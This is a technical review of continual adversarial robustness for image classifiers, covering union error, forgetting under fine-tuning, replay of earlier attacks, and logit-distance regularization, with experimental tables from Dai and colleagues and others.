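The position paper's abstract compares CAR with two older research goals, each of which suggests a simple strategy. The first is robustness to several known attacks at once, which suggests training a new classifier on everything in K(t) whenever the set grows. The second is robustness to unforeseen attacks, which suggests training one classifier to be as broadly robust as possible and never updating it.

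Retraining within the grace period can be hard because the most thorough methods attack every training image with every known attack, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. A grace period long enough for two attacks may be too short for ten. Never updating takes no time, but it makes δ_known hard to meet, since even the most broadly robust classifiers do badly on some attacks. Dai and colleagues propose fine-tuning the existing classifier as a compromise. Whether this meets the definition depends on the tolerances the defender picks.

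A classifier that never changes can only stay the same or get worse on the measure CAR uses, because each new attack can remove images from the union count but never add any. The ordinary ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 classifier would fare as follows if its owner learned of three more attacks and did nothing. The averages are calculated from its published accuracies on the separate attacks.

| Known attacks | Average accuracy | Union accuracy |
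|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70% | 69.70% |
| ℓ2, StAdv | 35.89% | at most 2.08% |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ | 33.40% | at most 2.08% |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor | 36.28% | 1.24% |

Updating can raise the union accuracy again, but only up to a limit. Adding an attack to the knowledge set never lowers any classifier's union error, so it never lowers the minimum achievable error either. An error tolerance that was reasonable for one attack may therefore be impossible to meet for ten, however long the defender trains.

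With present methods, this already happens at four attacks. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Dai and colleagues, the best union accuracy on all four was 37.44%, from a classifier trained from scratch. No method in that comparison would meet a tolerance of 50%, though the ℓ2 classifier easily meets it while ℓ2 is the only known attack. Better methods or larger networks may improve this. Dai and colleagues suggest adding parameters during fine-tuning, since a network may need more capacity as the number of attacks grows.

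A defender could instead set a moving target, such as keeping union accuracy within five points of a classifier retrained on all known attacks. This target stays attainable, but the defender has to train the second classifier for comparison, which takes a lot of compute and may finish long after the grace period. A moving target can also hide a decline. If the retrained classifier's union accuracy falls to 15%, a defender at 12% meets the target even though an attacker can fool its classifier on most images.

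### Which error to measure

Average error is the obvious alternative to the union loss, but it can fall when the knowledge set grows, even if the classifier stays the same. In the table above, average accuracy rises from 33.40% to 36.28% when the defender learns of ReColor. The defender is no safer, because attackers now have one more option. The average rises only because the classifier does better on ReColor than on most of the other attacks.

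An average makes sense if the defender knows how often each attack occurs, because weighting the errors by those frequencies gives the share of attacked images that the classifier will get wrong. But the frequencies change as attackers switch to attacks that work better. If StAdv works 98% of the time and ℓ2 attacks work 30% of the time, anyone who can use StAdv will soon do so.

One very hard attack can dominate union error, as StAdv does here. A defender could halve the errors under ReColor, and union error would barely change. The decision to add an attack to K(t) therefore matters a great deal.

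Even union error can underestimate the danger, because it counts each test image once, while an attacker who finds one altered image that fools the classifier can send it repeatedly. Union error also leaves out combined attacks on one image, unless the defender treats each combination as another attack in K(t). This is hard because each new attack type more than doubles the number of combinations. Four types give 15 selections of one or more, and twelve give 4,095, before counting different orders. Combined changes are also more likely to alter what the picture shows.

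Union error is still the best of these choices for a security goal, but it makes sense to report the accuracy on each attack beside it, so that readers can see whether one attack caused a bad score. Recovery time also needs its own number, because under CAR missing the deadline by an hour counts the same as missing it by a year.

### How often new attack types appear

A sensible grace period depends partly on how often new attacks arrive, but there is little evidence about this. Dai and colleagues justify CAR partly by the rapid development of new attack types, but the four papers they cite for this date from 2018 to 2021. Their longer survey lists pixel-shifting attacks from 2018, several types from 2019, including color, JPEG and weather attacks, and attacks based on perceptual distances from 2021. The latest entry, from 2023, concerns a hardened version of LPIPS. The list isn't exhaustive,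 but it suggests that roughly one or two new types were published a year over that period. At that rate, a grace period of a few weeks would leave the stricter tolerance in force most of the time. Private discoveries, which no list of papers would include, could be much more frequent.

Automation could speed this up. *L-AutoDA* (2024) already used language models to design attack algorithms. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defenses for image classifiers. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the defenses in real research code and 87% of simplified, homework-style ones. An earlier version of the paper reported a best result of 21% on real defenses. These figures come from 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, and current models would probably do better.

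But breaking a defense is different from inventing an attack type. The agents mostly needed a better search for adversarial examples within limits that the defense already claimed to handle. Under the CAR definition, finding a better search wouldn't start a new grace period, because it doesn't add an attack to K(t).

There is less evidence on new types of attack. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) describes an automated search through a generative network's images for ones that fool a classifier, with success rates of up to 75% on pictures of objects. These attacks go beyond small pixel changes, but the researchers chose the kind of attack and automated only the search. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents whose algorithms for attacking language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but also reports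 that "Genuinely new ideas are rare". Automated systems may therefore strengthen familiar attacks sooner than they produce unfamiliar ones, though results on language models may not carry over to images.

Direct replies to the position paper seem to be rare. Talluri discusses CAR briefly and focuses on the lack of field data. He notes that the 2025 experiments use a closed list of attacks and provide no guarantees for other types. He also writes that no academic lab currently monitors deployed systems at scale to see how attacks change over the years, and proposes that companies share such records with researchers.

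## How much earlier robustness is lost when a classifier is fine-tuned on a new attack?

Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier on a new attack alone can destroy most of its robustness to an earlier one. Including the earlier attacks in each update prevents most of this loss. The main evidence is a 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues, who updated a classifier three times as new attacks arrived and tested it on all four attacks after each update.

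### Continual robust training

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network from its present weights, usually briefly and in small steps. Dai and colleagues build a procedure on it, continual robust training (CRT):

1. Before deployment, the defender runs adversarial training against the attacks known at that time.
2. When a new attack becomes known, the defender adds it to the knowledge set K(t) and chooses a rule F, which picks a known attack for each training image.
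3. The defender fine-tunes the deployed classifier on the altered images and puts the updated version into service.
4. When another attack appears, the defender repeats steps 2 and 3 from the latest weights.

With m training images, each update tries to minimize

J(h, t) = (1/m) Σᵢ L(h(P(xᵢ, yᵢ, h)), yᵢ), where P = F(K(t), (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The simplest rule F always picks the newest attack. Other rules also bring back older attacks, which researchers call replay.

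The main experiment trains a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs against ℓ2 attacks. It then introduces StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks in that order, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each update. All four attacks have their usual strengths. The learning rate, which scales every weight change, falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during initial training and stays at 0.001 during fine-tuning, so the updates are about as gentle as those at the end of initial training. Dai and colleagues keep the weights from the epoch that performs best against the attacks used in training.

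### Training on the new attack alone

When each update used only the newest attack, the accuracies (in percent) were:

| Latest attack in training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial) | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 41.05 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.95 |
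| ReColor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

The StAdv update raised accuracy under StAdv attack from 2.08% to 54.50%, but accuracy under ℓ2 attack fell by 24 points and accuracy on unaltered images fell by ten. The classifier also lost most of its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, which the defender had not yet encountered.

StAdv accuracy then fell to 11.17% after the ℓ∞ update and to 3.93% after the ReColor update. In a separate run, a classifier trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 14.87% under StAdv, so ten epochs on ℓ∞ had apparently undone nearly all of the StAdv training. After three updates, the classifier's accuracy was close to its starting value on every attack except ReColor. A defender who tested only the newest attack after each update would have thought all three updates were successful.

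Longer updates did not help. With 25 epochs per update, accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell to 44.17% after fine-tuning on StAdv, and accuracy against StAdv fell to 8.79% after fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that robustness to past attacks gradually weakens as training moves on to new ones. Its sequence includes FGSM (a one-step gradient attack) and the Square Attack, but these are methods of searching for adversarial inputs and may not be new types of attack.

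ℓ2 accuracy recovered to 70.53% after the ℓ∞ update, even though that update included no ℓ2 attacks, probably because the two attacks allow many of the same changes. An ℓ2 change of length 0.5 that is spread evenly over 255 or more of an image's 3,072 values stays within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and only more concentrated changes exceed it. Training on ℓ∞ attacks therefore covers much of what an ℓ2 attacker can do, and the classifier trained only on ℓ∞ attacks scored 59.48% under ℓ2 attack. The updated classifier scored about 11 points higher, perhaps because it retained some robustness from its original ℓ2 training.

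Dai and colleagues also ran the attacks in the order ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2, and this time the ℓ2 update restored most of the lost ℓ∞ accuracy. Accuracy under ℓ∞ fell from 51.44% to 31.14% after the StAdv update and to 25.27% after the ReColor update, then rose to 44.93% after the ℓ2 update. StAdv accuracy fell from 55.88% to 12.77% after the ReColor update and recovered only to 18.06% after the ℓ2 update. Neither sequence contains another attack that moves pixels, so no later update could restore StAdv robustness the way the ℓ2 update restored ℓ∞ robustness.

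### Separating forgetting from trade-off

Some of the lost ℓ2 accuracy may be the price of withstanding StAdv at all. To estimate this price, a defender can train a new classifier on both attacks from the start and see how well it does on ℓ2. The loss then splits into two parts:

- Trade-off = accuracy before the update − accuracy of the jointly trained classifier
- Forgetting = accuracy of the jointly trained classifier − accuracy after the update

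The result of joint training depends on how it combines the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, propose two objectives. The worst-attack objective runs every attack on each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. The average objective trains on all the versions and averages their losses. If an image has a loss of 0.4 under ℓ2 and 1.9 under StAdv, the worst-attack objective uses only the StAdv version, while the average objective uses both, for a loss of 1.15.

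Dai and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch with each objective. A classifier trained on ℓ2 and StAdv with the worst-attack objective scored 58.65% on ℓ2. Of the 24.25 points lost in the StAdv update, about 11 are therefore trade-off and 13 are forgetting. The table applies the same calculation to three losses from the experiments, in percentage points:

| Accuracy lost | Joint training objective | Joint classifier's accuracy | Trade-off | Forgetting |
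|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, after StAdv update | Worst attack | 58.65% | 11.05 | 13.20 |
| ℓ2, after StAdv update | Average | 62.17% | 7.53 | 16.72 |
| StAdv, after ℓ∞ update | Worst attack | 52.33% | 2.17 | 41.16 |
| StAdv, after ℓ∞ update | Average | 45.81% | 8.69 | 34.64 |
| ℓ∞, after StAdv update (other order) | Worst attack | 44.96% | 6.48 | 13.82 |
| ℓ∞, after StAdv update (other order) | Average | 30.05% | 21.39 | −1.09 |

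The collapse of StAdv accuracy after the ℓ∞ update is mostly forgetting under either objective. When the attacks come in the other order, the loss of ℓ∞ accuracy is mostly forgetting if the comparison classifier was trained on the worst attack, but entirely trade-off if it was trained on the average. Dai and colleagues argue that this forgetting is independent of any trade-off because classifiers trained from scratch reached at least 40% accuracy under ℓ∞, but their classifier trained on the average objective scored only 30.05%.

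The worst-attack objective seems the better basis for comparison in these cases. For the original StAdv update, it produced a more accurate classifier than fine-tuning did under both attacks (58.65% against 45.45% on ℓ2, and 57.21% against 54.50% on StAdv). The 13 points of forgetting therefore brought no additional StAdv robustness. The average objective kept more ℓ2 accuracy, but its StAdv accuracy was only 50.92%, so part of its ℓ2 advantage came from weaker adaptation to StAdv.

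Even the 11-point trade-off may be avoidable. It was measured with one training method on one network, and a better method could reduce it. A classifier fine-tuned with adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), which penalizes changes in the network's outputs, reached 62.22% on ℓ2 and 61.50% on StAdv, beating the jointly trained classifier on both. Dai and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

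On ImageNette, ℓ2 accuracy fell much less after the StAdv update, from 83.95% to 77.86%. Joint training with the worst-attack objective gave 76.87%, slightly less than fine-tuning, so there was no forgetting relative to that baseline. StAdv accuracy rose after the ℓ∞ update, from 68.31% to 73.10%. These experiments used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and an ℓ2 limit of 1.

The two attacks seem to conflict less on ImageNette's larger photographs, since joint training reached a union accuracy of 75.57% on them and only 51.72% on CIFAR-10. But the updates also changed the ImageNette classifier less. After the first update, it scored 68.31% on StAdv, nine points below the jointly trained classifier. After the ℓ∞ update, it scored 27.21% on ℓ∞, compared with 41.15% in a run with 25 epochs per update. ImageNette has far fewer training images than CIFAR-10, so ten epochs probably involve fewer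 gradient steps, which give the classifier less opportunity to learn the new attack and to lose its earlier robustness.

Forgetting did appear on ImageNette in the final update, when training on ReColor lowered the classifier's StAdv accuracy from 73.10% to 54.73%. Classifiers trained from scratch on all four attacks scored 70.70% on StAdv with the worst-attack objective and 66.06% with the average objective, so at least 11 of the 18 points lost count as forgetting.

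### Why robustness to different attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some classification problems no training method can avoid a trade-off. Their example has two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. One feature, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. The other d features each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered on η times the label, where η = α/√d for some constant α. Each of these d features is very weakly correlated with the label, but together they are quite informative.

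Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. The attacker may either change every feature by up to 0.04 (an ℓ∞ attack) or make changes that add up to at most 2 (an ℓ1 attack). There are two obvious ways to classify:

- **Use x₀ alone.** The ℓ∞ attack moves x₀ by only 0.04, which never changes its sign. The ℓ1 attack can spend its whole allowance on x₀ and turn +1 into −1.
- **Add up the other features.** When the label is +1, the sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. The ℓ1 attack can move the sum by only 2. The ℓ∞ attack can lower it by 400, and the sign is then wrong about 98% of the time.

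Combining the two sources of information doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker lowers each small feature by 0.04 on inputs labeled +1, and the ℓ1 attacker reverses x₀ on inputs labeled −1. In both groups, x₀ is then +1 with probability p₀ and the small features center on −0.02. The groups have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. If it labels 70% of one group correctly, it labels 30% of the other correctly. The same holds with the labels swapped, so the error averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

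Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. A classifier that relies on x₀ withstands ℓ∞ changes, but the attacker can move x₀ to a position where it is hard to find among the other features. If the classifier ignores every position x₀ could move to, it must rely on the small features, which the ℓ∞ attack can reverse. The conflict between ℓ2 changes and StAdv may have a similar cause, though the theorem doesn't cover StAdv.

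The conflict between attacks is much less extreme on real images, which Tramèr and Boneh note are far more complex than their artificial data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the loss of robustness was moderate. Classifiers trained on a single attack scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 changes. Without any conflict, one classifier could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. Classifiers trained on both attacks reached 61.1% with the worst-attack objective and 59.4% with the average objective.

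The jointly trained classifiers labeled 100% of the training images correctly, so the trade-off appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the classifiers may have memorized more because they failed to find features that withstand both attacks. If so, more training images might reduce the trade-off, though they would not in the artificial problem.

### Replaying earlier attacks

In other kinds of continual learning, replay often means keeping old training data. Here, the defender only has to keep the procedure for generating each attack and can run it on any training image. The resulting adversarial examples target the classifier's current weights, which makes them more useful than examples saved from an earlier version, because attackers will aim at the updated classifier.

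A defender can use the worst-attack or average objective for fine-tuning as well as for training from scratch. Both require running every known attack on every image, so generating adversarial images for four attacks takes about four times as much computation as for one. Picking one attack at random for each batch takes less computation.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, also use one attack per batch but choose more often the attacks on which the classifier does badly. The probability of choosing attack P is

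Pr(P) = err(P) / Σ err(Q), summed over all attacks Q in the training set

where err(P) is the running average of the classifier's error on batches that used P. Their reasoning is that the worst attack mostly determines union error. Dai and colleagues extend the rule to other types of attack and use the running average of the loss instead.

Suppose the running average errors are 40% on ℓ2, 60% on StAdv, 70% on ℓ∞ and 30% on ReColor. Dividing each by their sum, 200%, gives selection probabilities of 20%, 30%, 35% and 15%. Suppose the trainer's random draw selects StAdv. The trainer runs StAdv on the whole batch, records an error of, say, 50%, and updates the weights. If the old StAdv average came from nine batches, the new one is (9 × 60 + 50)/10 = 59%. The other averages stay the same, so the probability of choosing StAdv next time falls from 30% to 59/199, or 29.6%.

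Croce and Hein tested this on ℓp attacks, with an ℓ1 limit of 12. They left ℓ2 attacks out of the training altogether. For a linear classifier, robustness to the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks implies robustness to every change that is a weighted average of the two kinds. These averages include all ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.62, which is more than the usual limit of 0.5. Neural networks aren't linear, but the prediction held up well. The table shows a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ before and after three epochs of fine-tuning, in percent:

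| Fine-tuning | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Random attack | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Worst attack | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| Error-weighted, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

With replay, ℓ∞ accuracy fell by only three to five points. Training from scratch with the worst-attack objective gave 45.7% ℓ∞ accuracy, half a point more than fine-tuning with the same objective, so nearly all of that loss came from the trade-off between robustness to different attacks rather than from fine-tuning.

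Croce and Hein also fine-tuned a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, on a single new attack. Its accuracy was initially 65.6% under ℓ∞ and 8.1% under ℓ1. Three epochs on ℓ1 alone raised ℓ1 accuracy to 70.2% but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy to 33.9%. The error-weighted method, which replays the old attack, gave 58.3% on ℓ1 and 54.3% on ℓ∞, so it preserved 20 more points of ℓ∞ accuracy but ended 12 points lower on ℓ1. Fine-tuning on ℓ2 alone lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only to 47.4%, which fits the idea that ℓ2 changes are closer to ℓ∞ changes than ℓ1 changes are.

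The weighting made little difference. For the ResNet-18, choosing between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with equal probability gave the same union accuracy as weighting the choice when the starting classifier had been trained on ℓ∞. Union accuracy was 0.5 points lower when the starting classifier had been trained on ℓ2 and 0.7 points lower for ℓ1, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the benefit evidently comes from including both attacks.

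### What replay achieved in the main experiment

Dai and colleagues repeated their sequence with two kinds of replay, again without ALR. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Latest attack | Replay rule | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | Worst attack | 83.73 | 57.07 | 58.67 | 12.51 | 49.03 | 51.32 |
| StAdv | Error-weighted | 84.70 | 57.88 | 54.27 | 14.38 | 51.08 | 48.13 |
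| ℓ∞ | Worst attack | 83.16 | 65.63 | 56.68 | 36.90 | 65.69 | 35.18 |
| ℓ∞ | Error-weighted | 85.05 | 67.30 | 48.07 | 33.38 | 62.52 | 28.96 |
| ReColor | Worst attack | 83.64 | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 |
| ReColor | Error-weighted | 86.64 | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 |

Both rules nearly eliminated forgetting after the StAdv update, keeping ℓ2 accuracy within two points of the jointly trained classifier's 58.65%. Worst-attack replay also gave better StAdv accuracy than training on StAdv alone. Its main loss of accuracy on a new attack came with the ℓ∞ update, where it reached 36.90% instead of 41.63%.

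With worst-attack replay, union accuracy still fell from 51.32% to 35.18% after the ℓ∞ update. Little of this drop came from forgetting, since ℓ2 accuracy rose and StAdv accuracy fell by only two points. The main cause was the classifier's low accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which was 36.90%.

The two replay rules differed most on StAdv. With worst-attack replay, StAdv accuracy hardly changed over the three updates. With error-weighted replay, it fell from 54.27% to 48.07% and then 44.81%. This may be because error-weighted replay uses StAdv in only some of the batches. If the sampling followed the test errors after the last update, StAdv would get about 30% of the batches, or roughly three of the ten epochs. Longer updates helped, which fits this explanation. With 25 epochs per update, StAdv accuracy ended at 49.57% and union accuracy at 31.21%.

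Replay also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. After all three updates, worst-attack replay labeled 83.64% of them correctly, compared with 90.41% for the classifier fine-tuned on each new attack alone. That classifier had a union accuracy of only 2.49%, so a defender who expects attacks would have little reason to prefer it, but the difference of nearly seven points would matter for a service that is rarely attacked.

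Replay may also make the StAdv and ReColor tests less reliable. Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several attacks can produce networks on which gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Their MNIST handwritten-digit classifier, trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, seemed to withstand gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. They did not report this problem on CIFAR-10, but a gradient-free StAdv attack would help check the replay results.

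The attack used in initial training still affected robustness after three updates with replay. When two classifiers were trained on the same four attacks with worst-attack replay, the one that started with ℓ∞ finished with a union accuracy of 41.48%, five points higher than the one that started with ℓ2. Most of its advantage was on ℓ∞, where it scored 44.21%, compared with 37.77% for the other classifier. Three short updates don't seem to remove the influence of the 100 epochs of training before deployment, so a defender who already knows several attacks should choose carefully which one to train on first.

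## Can penalizing changes in the outputs preserve old robustness and prepare for unseen attacks?

Replay only works with known attacks, so it can't protect a classifier when a new one first appears. Dai and colleagues therefore penalize large changes in the network's outputs when an attacker alters an image, during both initial training and fine-tuning. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.08% to 48.23% before the classifier had trained on that attack. When the classifier was then fine-tuned on StAdv, the penalty cut the loss of accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 24 points to less than eight.

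The ℓ2 result comes from a strong test and seems solid. The StAdv test was weaker, and based on other figures in the same paper, a harder one would probably give a much lower number.

### Why small output changes should help

The outputs here are the logits, the raw class scores that the network produces before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. An attack changes them to (2, 2.5, 0), so the network predicts the second class. The attack has moved the logits by a Euclidean distance of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5.

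The theorem behind the penalty relates such distances to the gap in loss between two attacks. Let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the average losses of a classifier h under the two attacks, with L₁(h) the larger. Let d₁(x) and d₂(x) be the largest distances that each attack can move the logits of image x. For n images drawn at random, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

L₁(h) − L₂(h) ≤ M₁ × (1/n) Σᵢ [d₁(xᵢ) + d₂(xᵢ)] + D, where D = M₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / (2n))

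M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. D allows for sampling error and shrinks as n grows. The proof has three steps:

1. For each sampled image, subtract the loss under the second attack from the loss under the first. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. The true gap is therefore at most the average gap in the sample plus D.
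2. Let x′ and x″ be the altered images that the two attacks choose. Their losses differ by at most M₁ × ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂, which is what it means for the loss to be M₁-Lipschitz. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, M₁ = √2 is enough.
3. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from h(x′) to h(x″) is no longer than the detour through the original logits h(x). It is therefore at most d₁(x) + d₂(x).

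If an ℓ2 attack can move an image's logits by at most 2 and StAdv by at most 3, the two attacked versions have logits at most 5 apart. Their cross-entropy losses differ by at most about 7.1. This bound is usually loose. In the three-class example, the attack raised the cross-entropy by about 0.96, compared with a Lipschitz bound of 3.5.

The same right-hand side also limits the gap between the union loss on both attacks and the loss on unaltered images.

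The first step of the proof has a small mistake. The difference between two losses can lie between −M₂ and M₂, a range of 2M₂, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the range were M₂. The correct D is twice as large. With 10,000 images, a 5% failure probability and M₂ = 1, D rises from about 0.014 to 0.027, which doesn't affect the argument.

The assumption that the loss is both Lipschitz and bounded is also a little awkward. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but unbounded. Dai and colleagues point out that the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, is bounded, but it isn't Lipschitz because it jumps when the predicted label changes. Cross-entropy with a cap would satisfy both conditions.

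### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares two attacks on one fixed classifier. Forgetting involves comparing different classifiers, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge their theory doesn't cover.

A network can also have a small gap but poor robustness to both attacks. A network that gives every image the same logits has d₁ = d₂ = 0, so its loss is identical under every attack, but it gets only 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. Dividing all logits by ten also makes the distances ten times smaller without changing any predicted label. The ordinary training loss discourages both shortcuts because it falls when the network separates the classes more confidently.

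The argument has a more serious gap for unseen attacks. The bound contains the distances for both attacks, but the trainer can directly reduce only the distance for a known attack. If training on ℓ2 attacks brings d₁ down to 1 and StAdv can still move the logits by 20, the bound is nearly useless. Experiments are needed to test whether reducing one distance also reduces the other.

Some evidence suggests that it can. Dai and colleagues tracked three classifiers, one without a penalty and two with different penalties, through 25 epochs of fine-tuning on ℓ2 and StAdv attacks. In all three, the sum of the logit distances rose and fell with the gap between union loss and ordinary loss. Both quantities were much lower with a penalty, though they still grew during fine-tuning in every run. With a penalty, the gap grew because the ordinary loss fell faster than the union loss, which also fell, whereas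 without one it grew because the union loss rose.

### Four ways to penalize output changes

For each penalty R, training minimizes the usual adversarial loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) uses the largest distance from the original logits, averaged over the m training images:

R_ALR = (1/m) Σᵢ max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

The ℓ2 in the penalty's name refers to how it measures distance between logits, and the penalty works with any attack type. If the largest distance in the three-class example is 2.5 and λ is 0.5, the penalty adds 1.25 to the loss on that image. C is the set of changes allowed to the initial attack during initial training, and to whichever attack the trainer picks for the batch during fine-tuning. For StAdv and ReColor, the trainer runs the attack's own search but looks for the greatest logit distance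 instead of the highest loss. This search takes a single step to save time, so it usually underestimates the maximum distance.

Variation regularization, which Dai and colleagues use as a baseline, instead penalizes the largest distance between any two altered versions of the image:

R_VR = (1/m) Σᵢ max over x′, x″ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

Variation regularization is always between one and two times ALR. It is at least as large because x″ may be the unaltered image, and at most twice as large because the distance between two altered versions is at most the sum of their distances from the original. If an attack can move the logits by 3 in one direction and by 1 in the opposite direction, ALR is 3 and variation regularization is 4. If it can move them by 3 both ways, the values are 3 and 6.

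The other two penalties, uniform and Gaussian regularization, measure how far the logits move when the trainer adds random noise to the image. They take less computation because they need no search, but random noise rarely moves the logits as far as an attack does.

### Accuracy on unseen attacks before any update

The main StAdv result comes from a classifier trained on ℓ2 attacks with λ = 1. ALR also raised this classifier's accuracy under two attacks it had not trained on, from 44.94% to 65.46% under ReColor and from 28.41% to 34.00% under ℓ∞. Its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stayed the same, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.7 points.

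A separate set of CIFAR-10 runs varied the strength of the penalty, again with ℓ2 as the only training attack. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| λ | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.08 | 70.02 | 29.38 | 0.79 | 33.69 |
| 0.1 | 90.40 | 69.70 | 31.78 | 2.27 | 38.16 |
| 0.2 | 89.49 | 70.49 | 33.43 | 4.29 | 42.80 |
| 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 34.16 | 17.44 | 51.04 |

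A weak penalty does almost nothing against StAdv. At λ = 0.5, the classifier's accuracy is 17.44%, which is better than random guessing but far below the 48.23% in the main experiment at λ = 1. These runs seem to have used a harder StAdv test than the main experiment, so the difference in λ probably explains only part of the gap.

All four penalties improved average accuracy over the twelve attack types that Dai and colleagues tested. For ℓ2-trained classifiers, the results in percent were:

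| Penalty | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | StAdv | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08 | 70.02 | 0.79 | 44.25 | 0.10 |
| Variation, λ = 0.2 | 89.99 | 70.38 | 13.41 | 48.94 | 5.40 |
| ALR, λ = 0.5 | 89.57 | 70.29 | 17.44 | 48.92 | 5.94 |
| Uniform noise, λ = 5 | 88.34 | 66.66 | 26.22 | 49.16 | 6.23 |
| Gaussian noise, λ = 0.5 | 86.89 | 68.19 | 16.54 | 49.33 | 4.18 |

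Uniform noise gave the best union accuracy here, and also for ℓ∞-trained classifiers. But it reduced accuracy more elsewhere, with the ℓ∞-trained classifier losing over ten points of ℓ∞ accuracy and 7.5 points on unaltered images. ALR and variation regularization preserved accuracy on the attack used in training, so they are safer for a defender who expects to keep facing that attack.

The benefit of ALR also depends on the first attack. When the initial training used StAdv, ALR at λ = 0.5 left ℓ2 accuracy at about 5% and didn't raise the average over the twelve attacks, while uniform noise at λ = 2 raised ℓ2 accuracy to 38.42%. A plausible reason is that StAdv only moves existing colors around, so penalizing its effect on the logits does little to prepare the network for independent changes to pixel values, which are what noise adds.

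### Robustness retained after updates

The main experiment applied ALR in initial training and in all three updates. When each update used only the newest attack, the accuracies in percent were:

| Latest attack in training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial) | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 |
| StAdv | 87.24 | 62.22 | 61.50 | 21.40 | 70.87 | 55.04 |
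| ℓ∞ | 88.74 | 69.15 | 47.33 | 42.08 | 68.62 | 36.66 |
| ReColor | 90.45 | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 |

ALR helped most in the first update, where ℓ2 accuracy fell by 7.62 points with ALR and 24.25 without it. The classifier trained with ALR also ended with higher accuracy on StAdv and on unaltered images. In the ℓ∞ update, ALR reduced the drop in StAdv accuracy from 43 points to 14.

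The ReColor update undid much of this. StAdv accuracy fell to 25.77%, less than half its level after the StAdv update, though still above the 3.93% reached without ALR. On ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the classifier with ALR finished about five and two points below the one without it. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* argues that constraining a network's shared weights doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, and the ReColor update is a fair example. ALR slows forgetting, but a defender who already has the old attacks has no reason to rely on it alone.

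Combining ALR with error-weighted replay gave a union accuracy of 55.83% after the StAdv update, compared with 48.13% for replay without ALR. Subtracting the accuracies of the classifier without ALR shows where this gain and the later ones came from, in percentage points:

| After the update on | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StAdv | +1.30 | +10.87 | not yet known | not yet known | +7.70 |
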